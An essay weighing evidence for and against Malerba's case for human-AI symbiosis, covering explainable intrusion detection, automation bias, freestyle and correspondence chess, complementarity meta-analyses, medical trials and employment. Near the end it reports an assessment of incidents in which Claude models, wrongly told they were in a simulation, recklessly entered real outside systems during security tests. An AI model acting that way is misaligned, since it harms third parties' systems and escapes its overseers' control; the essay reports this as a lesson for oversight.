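Malerba has co-authored research on explainable AI for detecting cyber-attacks. *PANACEA* (Al-Essa, Andresini and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that combines several neural networks. Malerba is the last of its four authors.

Combining networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three networks each misclassify 10% of network traffic and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or all three do:

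3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls to 2.8%. If all three fail on the same traffic, it stays at 10%.

*PANACEA* uses explanations to choose which neural networks to combine. The researchers first train candidate networks with adversarial training, which exposes them to inputs altered to fool them. An explanation method then measures how much each network's accuracy depends on each input feature. The researchers use these measurements to combine networks that rely on different features, because such networks are more likely to recognise different kinds of attack. They tested the method on three public datasets of network intrusions and one of malware. The project's code repository lists these as NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, an intrusion dataset from the CIC series and CIC-MalDroid20. They report that combining the techniques improved accuracy in distinguishing types of attack.

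The explanations in this method help to build a better detector, but they do not give the hospital analyst a reason for an alert. The same is true of the group's earlier paper, *An XAI-based adversarial training approach for cyber-threat detection*. In it, Andresini, Appice and Malerba (2022) turned explanations of individual classifications into new input features and used them to fine-tune the network, with good results on two datasets. A detector with fewer false alarms is easier to work with, but this is quite different from the use Malerba describes in his talk, where explanations help people understand and correct the machine.

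The same four authors continued this line of work in a May 2024 workshop paper, *Enhancing Cyber-threat detection coupling Deep Neural Ensemble Learning with XAI*. Malerba also co-supervised Al-Essa's doctoral thesis (2024), *Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Cyber-Threat Detection*, which includes a prototype for use in a company and examines how an attacker could use explanations to fool a detector. Malerba does not mention this risk of transparency in security work in his talk. Al-Essa has since led a follow-up with other researchers, *From Hardening to Understanding* (Al-Essa, Qatawneh and Al-Shamayleh, 2026). It compares adversarial training with adding explanation-derived examples to the training data, and both made the detector more accurate.

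### Do explanations produce well-placed trust?

In his slides, Malerba assumes that more transparent systems will earn more trust. For that trust to be well placed, explanations would have to make people rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether or not it was correct. The explanations were supporting details in ordinary language, the form Malerba recommends.

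An earlier medical experiment tested a different kind of explanation, images highlighting what had influenced an AI model's prediction. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American clinicians the predictions of AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with the images. The images did not significantly reduce the harm.

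Different methods also often give inconsistent explanations, as Dietz, Wehner and colleagues note in their work on network intrusion detection. An analyst who used two tools to explain the same alert could get two different answers, with no easy way to tell which was right.

This evidence can be countered, partly with findings from the same research. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check. In the hospital example, the analyst tested the explanation by marking the new address as legitimate and watching the score fall. Spoke 6's planned explanations, which users can question in a dialogue, could work the same way, provided the answers reflect how the system actually reached its output.

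### Do overseers catch errors and bias?

Article 14 and Malerba's argument both depend on people noticing when a machine goes wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant. These findings are discouraging for Malerba's argument and a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

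In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

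This is partly because an overseer sees one case at a time, while bias usually shows up only across many. A nurse using the triage system described above might find each of its decisions reasonable and never learn that it misses three times as many urgent cases among women as among men.

Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias before anyone uses the system. The Commission's experiment supports this early check, since decisions were less gender-biased when the system itself was fair. Training may also help. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

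Malerba could reply that these experiments gave people a finished recommendation, which is not the partnership he has in mind. Someone who works with a system for months might learn where it fails, as the analyst learned that her detector scores new destinations too high. But she found out quickly that the alarm was false, whereas a recruiter rarely hears how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. A system that adapts to the recruiter's choices could also learn the recruiter's prejudices. An auditor with access to all the decisions would have to compare outcomes across groups to detect this.

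## Do people and AI do better together than AI alone?

Malerba's main example of people and AI succeeding together is freestyle chess, in which players may consult a computer during the game. He writes that the winners were combinations of people and machines, rather than either alone. In his slides, he dates this result to tournaments in 2005.

The result is a strong reason to build symbiotic AI if it holds beyond chess. But if AI alone usually does better, there has to be a reason other than performance to keep a person involved.

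### What happened in freestyle chess

The idea grew out of Garry Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue, a 4–2 win in 1996 and a loss in 1997. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer on each side. *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It* (De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021), Malerba's source for the chess example, recalls that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier. With computers, the two drew 3–3. The machines took over the calculation, and much of Kasparov's advantage disappeared.

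The 2005 tournament took place online and allowed any mixture of people and computers. Its winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who entered as "ZackS". According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and suggest moves. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who had a strong human colleague and his own computers. Some of the grandmasters who took part had ratings about 1,000 points higher than the winners'. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with specialised hardware, had already been eliminated, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

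De Cremer and Kasparov conclude that the process matters more than the strength of either partner. In Kasparov's words, "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". Malerba draws the simpler lesson that people and AI do better together.

The tournament is weak evidence for either conclusion. Both finalists were human-computer teams, so the four-game final compared two ways of using computers. Only Hydra's elimination is evidence about how machines perform alone, and an entry based on Hydra won the next tournament in the series.

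By 2007 the advantage of human-computer teams was already less clear. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage. According to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), the machine finished only sixth in the final, which Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won with computer help. Ten years later an engine won a large freestyle event outright, and the best human-computer team came third.

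### Does a person still add anything to a chess engine?

Correspondence chess is the best place to look, because players may use engines freely and have days to think about a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how a person could once see further than the engine by studying a position for longer. In a 2017 game, he prepared a new twelfth move that engines had missed because it seemed at first glance to lose a piece.

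Edwards thinks neural-network engines have almost closed that gap. One of Edwards's two wins in the championship final came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make the opponent advance a single pawn, a plan too long for the engines to foresee, but only drew. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary decisive result in 120 games of that final, excluding the games of a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of them.

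In the next final, 126 games ended in draws, and the only ten wins followed the sudden death of one of the players, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Ten people shared the title.

The draws suggest that skilled people can no longer regularly improve on their engines, because otherwise somebody should have won a game. They do not prove that people add nothing. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so games between two flawless teams could not show which was better, and no engine played in these finals without a human partner.

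One recent study, Shoresh (2024), *Modeling the Centaur*, offers evidence on the other side. It simulated a team made up of Leela, a very strong chess engine, and Maia, a neural network trained to play as people do. A third network learned to choose whose move to use in a given position. The results showed a high potential for the pair to outperform either member alone, which suggests that the weaker player could, in principle, contribute something. But both the "human" and the manager that chose between the players were software.

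In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between people and AI remains one of the less explored topics. They also warn that even if people play better with an engine's help, the team may not play better than the engine alone.

### The arithmetic of complementarity

That warning applies well beyond chess. Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which is much harder to achieve than AI helping the person.

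Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer checks every answer. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but also overturns 9 answers that were right:

90 + 6 − 9 = 87

The team does worse than the AI alone. A second reviewer corrects the same 6 errors and overturns only 3 right answers:

90 + 6 − 3 = 93

Now the team does better than the AI alone. If both reviewers would have scored 80 by themselves, both did better with the AI, but only the second improved on the AI's own score.

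More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The team's accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c − aw

and the reviewer improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. This condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors can afford to spoil up to 5 of every 90 right answers when the AI is 90% accurate. When it is 99% accurate, the same reviewer can afford to spoil only 5 of every 990.

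### What the experiments found

The standard baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that statistically pools earlier experiments. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They took 370 effect sizes from these experiments, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

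The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one experiment in the collection, people and an AI system together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The first task was to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The second task was to classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

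The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. Tong overstates this difference by treating it as a clear split between failure in judgment and success in creation. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average gain was not significantly different from zero, although it was significantly different from the result for decision tasks.

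Most of these experiments used older AI, often simple classifiers, a limitation that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses. In October 2026 the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published *AutoAnalysis*, an update restricted to generative AI. They used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the numbers, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

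Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers have studied whether AI helps people much more often than whether people help AI. The automated method could also have introduced errors, since manual checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

Two patterns in the update are encouraging for Malerba. Teams did better, even compared with the stronger partner working alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Teams also showed larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect of explanations. These larger gains may come from the extra reliance that Kim and colleagues observed, which improves results when the AI is the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test in further experiments, because studies that divided the work may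 also have differed in other ways.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) looked at why complementarity is so hard to get. The researchers gave more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, questions on factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception. On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the participants' majority answer scored 49.9%. When a program chose between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was, the score rose to 69.3%.

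People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between their answers could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The program found few of those cases because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong ones.

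The participants came from an online recruitment service, and experts would have known more. Still, the system failed at knowing when and how to use human input, which is Malerba's third challenge and something his proposal would have to supply.

These studies are evidence against the claim that pairing a person with an AI is enough to outperform the AI alone. None of them followed a person and a system that adapted to each other over months, so they don't show whether such a pair could do better.

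### Two medical results

Two recent results in medicine seem to conflict. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report a Swedish trial in which radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, describes a study in which the AI system MAI-DxO diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than physicians.

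| | Swedish mammography trial | Microsoft diagnosis study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real screening of about 106,000 women, assigned at random | Simulated cases, in which the AI or a physician asked questions and ordered tests |
| Comparison | Radiologists with AI against two radiologists without it | AI alone against generalist physicians alone |
| Main result | Detected 80.5% of cancers with AI, 73.8% without | Very hard cases: AI 83%, physicians with reference materials 36%. More typical emergency cases: AI 80%, physicians 47% |
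| Does AI help the clinician? | Yes, in this setting | Not tested |
| Is AI alone better than the clinician? | Not tested | Yes, on these cases |
| Is the team better than AI alone? | Not tested | Not tested |

The Swedish result is good evidence for using AI in screening. False alarms did not increase, and cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference was not statistically significant. But no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

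Microsoft's study did not test physicians and AI working together either. The AI got about 17 in 100 of the very hard cases wrong. A physician who corrected 5 of those errors would improve the result only if they changed fewer than 5 of the 83 right answers to wrong ones. A physician who scores 36% alone might find that difficult, but might also notice something in a real patient that a simulated case leaves out.

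### Are autonomous systems still brittle?

Malerba's claim that autonomous AI is fragile in unfamiliar situations is weaker than it was. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In these tasks, an agent has to work with code it has never seen, handle unexpected errors, and change its plan when the first attempt fails. A system that broke down whenever it left its training examples could not do this.

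In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

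The models were capable enough to carry on in a situation they had misjudged, so they did not fail for lack of skill. The incidents are a better example of another of Malerba's complaints, that people outside the decision cannot step in. A person who was watching and knew what the test was supposed to include might have stopped it. But a misconfigured test is presumably a human mistake, and someone who follows every step of a day-long task loses much of the time the agent saves.

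### Does symbiosis protect jobs?

Malerba lists fewer job losses, or at least less fear of them, among the benefits of symbiotic AI. De Cremer and Kasparov similarly answer "probably not" when they ask whether machines will replace workers, but they also say that intelligent systems are already displacing people in manufacturing, services, recruitment and finance. They base their optimism on the idea that people have abilities machines lack, such as intuition and imagination, rather than on employment figures.

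In *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer predict that companies that cut staff will see early gains, but that companies that invest in helping their employees will do better in the long run, partly because of how employees respond. If they are right, some employers have a business reason to choose Malerba's approach. But the prediction is about company performance, and a company can grow while employing fewer people.

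Evidence from employment data is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work rather than to support their own. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours among 25,000 Danish workers.

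The American finding is the best support for Malerba here, but it compares occupations, which differ in many ways besides how people use AI. Both studies use data from before agents could do a day's programming, so neither is conclusive about what happens now.

Working with AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the Swedish trial, according to interim results that ecancer reported in January 2026. That could shorten waiting times where radiologists are scarce. A hospital that wants to save money could instead employ fewer radiologists, even though a radiologist still reads the scans.

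### Keeping people in control anyway

Malerba tends to conflate the claim that human-AI teams perform better with the claim that people should take part in decisions. The evidence against the first claim does not refute the second. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that helping people perform better is a sensible aim where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values.

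Sometimes the disagreement is only about how to measure performance. Suppose the AI's 10 errors in the earlier example were all missed tumours. The first reviewer finds 6 of them but sends 9 healthy patients for unnecessary tests, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. But if a missed tumour is five times as harmful as an unnecessary test, total harm falls from 50 units to 29. A hospital could reasonably prefer the AI with that reviewer to the AI alone.

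In other cases people may want control even when it leads to worse decisions. A court might insist that a judge decide whether someone goes to prison, because the defendant is owed a decision from a person who can answer for it. Accuracy does not settle that question, but if the judge makes more mistakes than the software, somebody has to accept those mistakes in exchange for accountability.

Human control is also worth its drawbacks only if the reviewer actually checks the AI's work. A reviewer who approves everything, through automation bias or lack of time, adds delay but no protection. Tong describes a further risk, from a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, that people who work with AI lose the knowledge that the AI lacks. They need that knowledge to catch the AI's errors, so working with AI could gradually remove the reason to involve them.

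People can control an AI agent without reviewing every answer by deciding in advance which systems it may enter, what it may change and when it has to stop and ask. In Anthropic's tests, a properly closed network would have kept the models out of other organisations' computers without anyone watching them work.
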